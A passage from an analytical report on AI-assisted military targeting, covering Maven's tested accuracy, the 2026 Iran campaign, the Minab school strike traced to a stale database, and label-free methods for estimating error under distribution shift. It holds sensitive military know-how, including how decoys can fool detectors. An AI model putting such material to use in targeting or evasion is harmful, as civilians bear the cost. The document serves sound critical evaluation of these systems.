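The army also missed an opportunity to check its forecasts of civilian harm. According to Kingsley, officers divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. They usually assumed that people had left a building at the same rate as its surroundings. A forecast of five civilian deaths is easier to test than a claim that someone secretly belongs to an armed group, because investigators can sometimes count the dead. But 11 officers said post-strike reviews rarely tried to count them, which made it almost impossible to assess the model. Human Rights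 Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding is a reason to expect errors, but it does not show how many there were.

### Maven's 60% against the analysts' 84%

Maven is the name of both a Pentagon programme and its main product, the Maven Smart System. The product combines several functions, and test results for one may not apply to the others. Its image recognition labels possible targets for an analyst to check. It can also rank the aircraft and weapons available for a strike by time, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. The user can then order the attack and watch its effects on the same screen. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

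In the best-known result from tests of its image recognition, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The comparison most likely first appeared in a February 2024 Bloomberg article. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of that article. The tests are therefore at least nearly three years old and cannot be used to measure Maven's accuracy in the 2026 campaign in Iran.

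Much of the training data came from deserts, and the software did worse in other environments. Some of the corps' early exercises were also fairly easy. In the summer of 2020, the software found a decommissioned tank in satellite images of a base in North Carolina, and soldiers confirmed the label before the system alerted a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an exercise later that year in which the target was an inflatable tank in the open.

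Reports of the comparison usually omit the number of images and the rate of false detections, so it is unclear what the percentages measure. Suppose the images contain 100 tanks. The software finds 60 and wrongly labels 5 other objects as tanks, while the analysts find 84 and wrongly label 20. The software's precision, the share of its labels that are right, is then 92%, against 81% for the analysts. If the published figures are shares of tanks found, the software could still have had better precision, but if they are shares of labels that were right, the analysts had better precision.

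The software could be useful even if it is less accurate than the analysts on each image. Suppose 10,000 images contain 100 tanks, and the analysts have time to examine only 1,000 images, chosen at random. Those images would contain about 10 tanks, and the analysts would find 8. The software could search all 10,000 images and find 60. It would probably also produce more false detections, which the analysts would need time to reject.

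Neither percentage measures how well analysts do when working with the software, which is how the army uses it. If analysts look only at the software's detections, they can remove false ones but cannot find the 40 tanks it missed. If they also search the same images themselves, and their mistakes are independent of the software's, together they would find 94 of the 100 tanks. The true figure would be lower, because the same camouflage would probably hide some tanks from both.

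More recent public assessments are less precise. In 2024, the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, graded the system "C", according to AFCEA, a US military communications and electronics association. He also described regular sessions in which staff stand over the analysts as the software labels objects. The corps tests its algorithms every 90 days, so it should have far newer scores than the 60%, but it does not appear to have published them.

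CSIS cites another result from the corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive evidence of productivity, but it does not measure how many targets each cell identified correctly. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, mainly because people can direct the system and validate its labels. This gives them a chance to catch errors but does not show how often they do.

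### Iran in 2026

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, greatly increased the scale of AI-assisted targeting. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by 8 April the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

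The White House maintained that all of these were legitimate military targets. For the targets that Maven recommended, this amounts to a claim of 100% precision, but the White House gave no sample, reference standard or account of how officials had checked. Journalists found destroyed civilian facilities, including a school in Minab where a US missile killed more than 170 people. Even 99% precision, which would be extraordinary, would mean 130 wrong targets out of 13,000.

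Officials have described Maven's role only in general terms. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Users can ask it for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* notes that Admiral Cooper, who said humans always made the final decision, did not name the tools his forces were using. Sandboxx also reports that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, but the number it nominated in Iran is not public.

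The strike totals cannot be used as a count of Maven's recommendations. Many of the first day's targets probably came from files that analysts had prepared before the war, in which case Maven may have done more to match them with aircraft than to find them. For other targets, it may have supplied the first detection. To check Maven's calibration, one would need to know which targets it recommended, what score it gave each one, and which recommendations officers rejected.

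The pace of the strikes is also not a measure of how carefully people reviewed them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time. With 20 reviewers always on duty, each target could get about 29 minutes of one person's attention, and with 200 it could get almost five hours. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, says the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

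The same software may also be used to check its own recommendations. RUSI lists post-strike assessment among the tasks for which armed forces use AI, and Klare reports that Maven can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists. If a system labels a building as a command post and later helps analysts confirm that the "command post" is destroyed, that confirmation is not evidence that the label was correct. An independent reference standard would need evidence that the system had not already used, such as a captured staff list or a visit to the site.

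### What drone video from Ukraine can confirm

Outcomes are less hidden in the war in Ukraine, because drones film many of the attacks. A small attack drone usually sends back pictures until just before impact, and a second drone may film what happens next. Crews also have a reason to record their attacks, because Ukraine gives units points for strikes confirmed on video, and units can exchange those points for equipment. Reviewers can often see from the footage whether the object hit was a tank and whether it burned.

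This makes video a good reference standard for some recommendations. If software labels an object as an armoured vehicle and clear close-range footage shows one, the label was right. But much of the software on Ukrainian drones only keeps the aircraft on a target that a pilot has already chosen. A high hit rate for such a drone is evidence that the software tracks well, but the pilot is responsible for the choice of target.

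Even good video can miss important facts. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed vehicles, so the type of vehicle may not show which side it belongs to. A convincing decoy can burn like the real thing. When a drone hits a house, the video seldom shows who was inside, and a video of a soldier may begin too late to show an attempt to surrender. Identification is usually easier near the front line, where most people are soldiers in uniform, than in Gaza, where the dispute is often over whether a man secretly belongs to an armed group. Success in Ukraine would therefore be weak evidence of success in Gaza.

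The videos are also a selected sample. Jamming can cut the picture before impact, and crews gain nothing by submitting a film of a mistake. Suppose software recommends 1,000 vehicles and crews attack 500 of them. Reviewers receive clear video of 400 attacks, and 380 of these show genuine enemy vehicles. The precision among these filmed attacks is 95%, but for all 1,000 recommendations it could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. The range would be much narrower if reconnaissance drones also filmed the 500 vehicles that the crews left alone. Drone video can often identify a vehicle without an attack, but it can seldom establish a person's role in an armed group.

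### Are these systems better than unaided analysts?

Defenders of targeting software reasonably argue for comparing it with unaided human analysts, who also make mistakes. The US team at El Buur, for example, mistook a woman and child for a single fleeing man while watching live video. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that machine learning could, in theory, help analysts combine more evidence and reach much more accurate decisions.

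The IDF told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the IDF has made a similar claim for the Gospel, and that critics call the claim unproven. The senior officer who described Lavender's 20-second checks also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may well distort human judgement, but software free of both would still apply a loose definition of "operative" if it had been trained on one.

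The public evidence does little to support the claim of greater accuracy. In the two direct comparisons described above, of Maven's image recognition and the Israeli language tool, people did better than the software. Each comparison tested the software alone on one narrow task, and the Maven result is old, so analysts with current software may still outperform analysts without it. To find out, an armed force would have to give both groups similar cases and judge their answers against evidence that neither the analysts nor the software had seen. It would also need to report each group's false positives, missed targets and time taken.

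A more accurate process could still make more mistakes in total if it produces many more targets. Kohavi's figures are 50 new targets a year without the Gospel and 100 a day with it. If precision rose from 80% to 95%, mistakes would still increase from 10 a year to five a day. For this reason, Ben Daniel argues that precision became an argument for using more force. In Dwoskin's investigation, Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America takes the opposite view, that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Measuring precision could not settle Misztal's argument, because it depends on how the war unfolds.

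Hidden outcomes only partly explain the lack of published comparisons. In an exercise with a known number of tanks, evaluators can check the results, and both the IDF and the 18th Airborne Corps have compared software's performance with people's. They could publish such results without revealing where any real target is, although an enemy might learn something about which disguises work.

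## Changed conditions and outdated data

Even a published result from an exercise would apply only to similar conditions. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of testing and use, can ruin the calibration of a system's scores even if the software stays the same. An armed force that rarely learns the truth about its targets may not notice that the scores have become unreliable.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

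| Shift | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Snow instead of desert | What the sensors record | What makes an object a valid target |
| New base rate | A search moves from the front line to a city | The share of true targets | How targets and non-targets look and behave |
| New meaning of the same signs | Civilians flee in convoys | How often a sign indicates a target | What the sign looks like |

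Snow changes how vehicles look, so a model trained on desert images may miss a snow-covered tank or give a snow-covered tractor a high score. Calibration can also fail if the mix of easy and hard inputs changes. In the earlier example, a score of 0.9 was right 95% of the time for vehicles in the open and 70% for those under cover. The average was 90% only because a fifth of the vehicles were under cover. In a wooded sector where four fifths are under cover, the average would be 75%, even though the software is no worse at identifying either group.

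Air Force Times cites a 2024 report that Maven's accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with a reported 60% overall. Maven's confidence scores could still be calibrated if they fell as much as its accuracy, but there are no public figures on whether they do.

The change in the convoy example is harder to detect. Suppose that in a quiet month, 90 of 100 vehicle columns moving at night are military, so software learns to give such columns a score of 0.9. Then fighting approaches a town and another 200 columns, all civilian, leave at night. Only 90 of 300 columns, or 30%, are now military. The area has the same numbers of soldiers and civilians as before, but more civilians are travelling at night. Their columns look just like the earlier ones, so the software still gives them a score of 0.9.

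An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Suppose software gives 100 objects a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are real missile launchers. If the enemy adds 60 decoys good enough to get the same score, only 90 of the 160 objects, or 56%, are real. The enemy can work out from each strike which features the software detects, and then imitate or hide them. Results from past strikes may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

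### Stale records

A stale record was once correct but no longer is. It differs from a model error, in which software draws the wrong conclusion from correct information. If a database still lists a building as a barracks after it has become a school, software that reports a barracks is working as its designers intended. Retraining the model would not help, because the fault is in the database.

If 2% of a database's entries become wrong each year and nobody updates them, about 18% will be wrong after ten years. An entry correctly scored at 95% when analysts verified it should then have a score of about 78%. A system that still displays 95% is miscalibrated, even without a modelling error. The remedy is to record when analysts last verified each entry, and either lower its score as it ages or verify it again.

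### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate is the easiest shift to correct if someone knows the new rate. Suppose a test set contains 500 true targets and 500 other candidates, and the software gives a score of 0.9 to 270 of the targets (54%) and 30 of the others (6%). The score is calibrated on this test set because 270 of the 300 candidates that received it, or 90%, are targets.

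Now the force uses the software where only one candidate in ten is a true target. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 are targets and 900 are not. The software gives a score of 0.9 to 54 of the targets (54%) and 54 of the others (6%), so a candidate with that score now has a 50% chance of being a target.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

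The old odds are 9 to 1. The base rate falls from one half, which has odds of 1, to one tenth, which has odds of 1/9. The new odds are therefore 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a probability of 50%. The table applies the formula to other scores, all calibrated where half the candidates are true targets.

| Score displayed | True chance if 1 in 2 are targets | If 1 in 10 are | If 1 in 100 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
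| 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the new base rate. If the force knows only that between 5% and 20% of candidates are true targets, a displayed score of 0.9 could mean a corrected probability anywhere from 32% to 69%. The formula also assumes that targets and non-targets still look and behave as they did in the test. In the convoy example, the share of soldiers in the population did not change, so correcting for that share would not reduce the error.

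### Why recalibration does not carry over

Developers often correct a model's scores after training. Dogah describes temperature scaling as the most widely used method for neural networks. It divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, which developers choose using cases with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. If a model gives a score of 90% to recommendations that are right only 75% of the time, this temperature corrects the score by turning odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, or 75%.

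The temperature used to scale the system's confidence scores is correct for the cases that the developers used to choose it. If only half of the recommendations rated at 75% are right in snow, the screen will still show 75%. Choosing a new temperature would require known outcomes from the snow, which the force lacks.

If the base rate has changed, temperature scaling might not correct the scores even when outcomes are known, because a higher temperature pulls every score towards 50% but never past it. Where one candidate in a hundred is a true target, a score of 90% should become 8%, which no temperature can achieve. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, replaces each score with the share of candidates with similar scores that were correct in the test data, while keeping the scores in order. It could turn 90% into 8% if the developers had outcomes from the new conditions, but with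 the old outcomes it would still give 90%.

According to Dogah's summary, Ovadia and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) showed that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly holds up. A force that checked only accuracy in a new theatre could therefore miss the drop in calibration. Dogah also cites a later study by Wiles and colleagues, which found that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. This is encouraging for image recognition, but even a larger training set would not include the fact that civilians began using a road last night.

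More recently, *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) found that confidence can depend only weakly on evidence in models that answer questions about video. One experiment used 4,800 clips, in pairs with the same question and source video. One clip in each pair contained the evidence needed for the answer and the other did not. The model's confidence was higher for a clip with the evidence than for one without it only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity ranked them correctly 83% of the time.

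A model can be confident without the evidence because it relies on what is usually true, such as the usual colour of an object that has not yet appeared. Software that classed a column of vehicles as military because earlier columns had been would fail in the same way once civilians began to flee. The readout also ranked clips usefully in video collections that Ben-Ami and colleagues had not used to fit it. It is therefore a promising warning signal, but ranking clips well does not show that its scores are calibrated probabilities.

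### More targets from the same model

Precision can fall even if neither the model nor the conditions change. Suppose a system's scores are perfectly calibrated, and it gives 1,000 people a score of 0.9, 2,000 a score of 0.7 and 4,000 a score of 0.5. A commander who wants more targets then lowers the score required for a recommendation.

| Lowest score accepted | Recommendations | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
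|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 700 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 4,300 | 2,700 | 61% |

The final list has seven times as many targets as the first and 27 times as many mistakes. Overall precision is 61%, but only half of the last 4,000 people added to the list are correctly identified.

When a force lowers the score required for its target list, officers need to see each person's score to take the change into account. They can't do so if they know only that someone is on the list and that the list was once reported to be 90% accurate. The force may also have no outcomes for the lower scores if it never acted on them before. If it also searches new districts for targets, the base rate may fall, and then even the scores it had checked would be too high.

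### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school was next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), hundreds of pupils were probably inside when staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran. Teachers phoned parents to collect their children, and some parents had arrived by the time the missiles hit.

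Estimates of the death toll rose, then fell. Iranian state media reported about 150 dead by the next day and 168 soon afterwards, according to the Associated Press. By 11 March, Iranian officials had reported at least 175. The state broadcaster later lowered the toll to 155, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155*: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician.

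Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. This is probably the best estimate, because it is based on a list of names that others can check. The number of missiles is also uncertain. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three struck the compound, while according to other accounts, two hit the school and its grounds.

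None of these differences affects whether the target was correct. In Somalia, the US military and outside investigators could disagree about whether a dead man belonged to al-Shabaab, but nobody has to settle a question like that to know that a primary school full of children was the wrong target.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the building as a military target.

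The change was easy to see in satellite images. Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off from the base, the nearby watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. A sports field was also painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

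At least one US analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. But the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

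The way the military files targets may also have helped preserve the error. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that the whole compound had a single catalogue entry, and that one of its several aim points was on the building that later became the school. This is an inference, not a finding. A former defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once analysts enter a target, it might not be reviewed again until commanders consider a strike.

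Several safeguards could still have stopped the attack. The no-strike list should have included the school, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian harm, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. The Pentagon had cut the office that was updating it. The target software also had alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

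Outdated data can cause targeting errors even without AI. In 1999, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting US air strike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were overstretched.

### Was AI to blame?

Early accounts mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who said the base was probably on a list compiled long before the war. They said the military mostly used AI at the time to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison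 of satellite images could have revealed the school.

That argument is only partly convincing. Software would have found the school if someone had set it to search the internet or compare old and new images, but if it had only read the target database, it would have repeated the error faster than a person could.

Later reports give AI a larger role. Klare writes that, according to a preliminary assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed four causes: overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026) relays this report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that overstates the finding by naming only AI.

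Sources also disagree about the role of Claude, the language model Anthropic supplied for use with Maven. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* says that Claude helped coordinate other parts of the system and did not recommend targets itself. Neither account shows that Claude or any other model independently identified the school as a military building.

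These explanations are compatible. People failed to update the database, and Maven may then have passed the old entry to commanders who had little time to question it. If so, the software made the error more dangerous but did not introduce it. Confirming this would require knowing where the recommendation came from, what the screen displayed and whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike.

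### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon has investigated these questions but has not published its answers. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command then kept it for further review. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of damage assessment had pointed to US responsibility within a week. Nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence.

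A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, but other sources said both could have gone ahead together. They also said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the information could have helped commanders still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes.

In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the Minab school report would stay secret at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon did not appear to have released it by early December. By contrast, within a month of a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility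 and gave details.

### Which checks would have missed the error?

It is not publicly known whether any software gave the school a confidence score. If the school did get a score of 95%, most checks on that score would have revealed nothing wrong.

The software would have passed a test using labelled satellite images if the labels came from the same database, because the building would have been labelled "military". Raising the score required for a strike would not have helped either, since a target that had been on file for years could easily have had one of the highest scores. A damage report that recorded only whether the missile hit its aim point would have counted the strike as a success.

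Even a check against the truth could have missed the problem if it measured only average precision. One wrong target among the 13,000 or more that US forces struck in the first 38 days lowers precision by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Grouping the results by type of target would have helped little if most of the other naval sites were valid. Grouping them by when each entry was last verified would have been more useful, because old entries share the same risk of being out of date. If investigators had found that 20% of a sample of ten-year-old entries were wrong, they would have had reason to distrust the others that old.

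Checking the database entry would have been more likely to save the school than checking the score. Albergotti's sources said reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing targets with public maps and requiring a person to look at any discrepancy. The school had its own website, according to Air Force Times, and appeared in Iranian business listings. But an automatic comparison would only have produced another warning, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

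## Estimating errors without knowing the outcomes

Checking a target directly takes time and access that a force may not have. Label-free estimation instead estimates a system's error rate from its inputs and the scores it outputs alone. This would suit an armed force well, because it always has both, even if it never learns whom it hit. But every such method relies on an assumption about how the scores relate to the truth in the new conditions.

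### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose software gives 1,000 people a score of 0.9 because they make short calls and often change SIM cards. In world A, this pattern still marks couriers for an armed group, and 900 of the 1,000 are combatants. In world B, most of the couriers have given up their phones, displaced civilians have started using phones as the couriers did, and only 300 of the 1,000 are combatants. Both worlds have the same call records, the same scores, and the same old cases with known outcomes that developers used to build the software.

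A method that uses only this information must give the same answer in both worlds. If it estimates a precision of 90%, it is right in world A and 60 points too high in world B. An estimate of 60% is 30 points off in each, and no estimate can be closer than that in both, however many people the software scores. A force could still check for scores that contradict each other, but consistent scores would pass that check in both worlds.

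*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that old labelled cases and new inputs determine a model's error rate on the new inputs only if they are consistent with just one relation between those inputs and their outcomes. If they are consistent with several, the model's error rate can differ from one to another, and no method can identify the true one. Researchers therefore have to assume that only certain kinds of shift occur between the old and new cases. A method's usefulness in war depends on whether its assumption is realistic there.

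### Reweighting old cases

If the mix of cases has changed, one can give old cases with known outcomes more or less weight until they match the new mix. The weight for each type of case is

weight = share among new cases / share among old cases

In the earlier example, 80% of the old vehicles were in the open, where precision was 95%, and 20% were under cover, where it was 70%. In a wooded sector, the shares are reversed, so each old vehicle in the open gets a weight of 0.25 and each one under cover a weight of 4. The estimated precision in the wooded sector is 0.8 × 0.25 × 95% + 0.2 × 4 × 70% = 75%. Applying the same weights separately at each score would give a new reliability diagram.

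Reweighting assumes that precision within each type has not changed and that the old cases include every type. The first assumption fails when decoys appear. If they halve the precision for vehicles under cover, the true overall precision is 47%, but the estimate is still 75%. The second assumption fails when it first snows, because there are no old cases in snow to reweight.

Faulty data can also make the method's estimates wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with software that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because two databases failed to connect and the system filled the gaps with zeros. A military system could face the same ambiguity if phones in a district appeared to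 stop moving, since people might be hiding or a phone mast might have lost power.

Leest and colleagues compared reweighting with a matching method, which pairs each new case with a similar old one and uses the old case's outcome. Matching assumes that only how the data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity.

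| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was correct. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old cases with known outcomes. They introduce the same fault into the old records, reweight them to match the current population, and measure how well the model performs on them. Across 12 datasets with missing data, the resulting estimates of F1 were off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had created the faults themselves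 and given the method the details. An armed force would need logs of which data feeds had failed and when each record was last updated.

The same idea could help with stale target databases. A force could take entries it has recently verified, compare them with the versions from ten years earlier, and count how many of the old versions are now wrong. That would give a rough error rate for other ten-year-old entries, if the verified ones were typical.

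### Reading accuracy from the scores

The simplest label-free method takes the average confidence score as the estimate of accuracy. If the average is 0.9, the estimate is 90%. The method assumes that the scores are calibrated, so it cannot be used to check whether they are.

A less circular method uses a threshold. Suppose a model was right in 850 of 1,000 old cases. Analysts find the score that 850 of those cases exceed, say 0.62. In the new conditions, only 700 of 1,000 cases exceed 0.62, so they estimate an accuracy of 70%. The scores need not be calibrated, but the relation between scores and mistakes must stay the same. Good decoys break this assumption because the model gives them high scores and is wrong about every one.

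*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts a model's confidence scores separately for each class of answer, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The researchers tested it on three image classification tasks and three tasks that involved outlining organs or lesions in medical scans, under 6,572 test settings in all.

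On the classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points, but its estimates of precision were off by 24.1 points, so a system with an estimated precision of 90% could easily have a true precision of 66%. The best existing method did worse on both, with errors of 4.9 and 27.3 points. Li and colleagues explain that precision is harder to estimate because MOVAL can adjust it using only the cases that the model flagged.

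This limitation is serious for targeting because precision is the figure an officer most needs. Li and colleagues advise treating the precision estimate as only a rough indication and confirming it with a modest sample of known outcomes, unless the base rate is similar to before and the class of interest is not extremely rare. They also advise using MOVAL only if, among other conditions, the definition of each class is unchanged and the population is similar. War can easily violate both of these conditions, for example if a force widens its definition of a combatant or civilians flee into the area.

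Using an estimated accuracy to correct the scores can make them less well calibrated. This happened in all five datasets Bahi tested, in which a model classifies items partly by their links to other items, much as targeting software might classify people by their contacts. In the worst case, the estimated accuracy was 81% when the true figure was 38%, and the correction raised the calibration error from 8.5 to 43.2 points. A correction based on the true outcomes reduced the error to 2.4 points, so the damage came from the wrong accuracy estimate rather than the method of correction.

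### Radar in changing seas

A test on radar shows how much better label-free estimates can be when their assumption holds. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 sets of recordings from a sea radar at Yantai in China. The radar observed buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in November 2022, as the sea grew rougher and calmer, and the data also included a simulated target. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a different set, and tested each detector on the other 70, giving 560 estimates.

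When the task was to decide whether a target was present, five older methods based on the detectors' scores misjudged the error rate by an average of 27 to 32 points. This average gives equal weight to detectors with low and high error rates. The older methods were least accurate for the detectors that had deteriorated most, because these detectors were often confident in their mistakes. Two new methods were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points. With five classes to distinguish, the new methods were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points, and the older methods by 31 to 38.

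The new methods compare the mix of a detector's predictions with the mix of correct labels in its training data. Suppose 30% of the training examples contained a target, but the detector reports a target in only 10% of examples from rough seas. If the true rate in rough seas is still 30%, the detector must be wrong in at least 20% of those examples, however confident it is.

Zang and colleagues assume that the base rate has hardly changed, which is plausible for a radar watching the same stretch of water for three days. But if a fleet has left port and only 10% of examples now contain a target, the method would give an error rate of about 20% even for a perfect detector. An armed force could not safely make this assumption, because the number of targets in an area often changes during a war and is one of the things the force is trying to learn.

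### Estimating a new base rate

One can instead try to estimate the new base rate from the share of cases that the software flags. If the software's sensitivity and specificity are known from earlier tests, then

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The screening system described earlier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If it flags 7.55% of a population, the estimated base rate is (0.0755 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 3%. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of about 36%, as before.

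*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this method. The method assumes that the data on targets and the data on non-targets each look the same as they did in the test. Displacement can break this assumption. Israeli software reportedly gave people higher scores for frequently changing their address or phone number, which civilians fleeing a bombardment may also do.

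Suppose the true base rate is still 3%, but the specificity has fallen to 92% because more civilians now resemble militants. The system then flags 10.46% of the population, and the formula gives a base rate of 6.4%. The estimated precision rises from 36% to 55%, while the true precision falls to 26%. The method counts the extra false alarms as combatants, so a commander would become more confident in a system that had become less reliable.

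*Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) considers a researcher who has labelled examples of one class from the old conditions and unlabelled cases from the new ones. Without limits on how each class may have changed, different base rates can explain the new cases equally well, so more data would not show which rate is correct.

### Comparing models that disagree

If two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of cases, their average error rate is at least 10%, with no assumption needed. Even when they agree, both may be wrong. As Zang and colleagues point out, models with the same design and training data may well make the same mistakes, in which case comparing them underestimates the error rate.

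Using models from different origins should help. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the answers of the model under test with those of an outside foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many purposes. It estimates the first model's performance by measuring how closely that model agrees with the combined answers, and reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods across a range of datasets. But an outside model would not help in the example of the two worlds if it had also learned to treat frequent SIM changes as a sign of a courier.

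Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement to raise an alarm instead of estimating an error rate. Their method, D3M, works as follows:

1. Train a model in a way that also yields many slightly different versions of it, all consistent with the training data.
2. Draw many batches of familiar cases and record, for each batch, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model.
3. Calculate the same figure for a batch of new cases.
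4. Raise an alarm if the new figure is in the top 10% of those recorded for familiar batches.

The last step sets the false alarm rate at about 10% when nothing has changed. The table shows how often the method detected real declines in performance, by number of new cases in the batch.

| New conditions | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
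| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

These are useful detection rates for so few cases, especially for the tissue images. But the results for heart disease varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points even at 50 cases. In another test, on hospital records, the researchers trained a model on data from before 2018 and tested it on later records in half-year batches. The model's performance hardly changed, and the method raised few false alarms.

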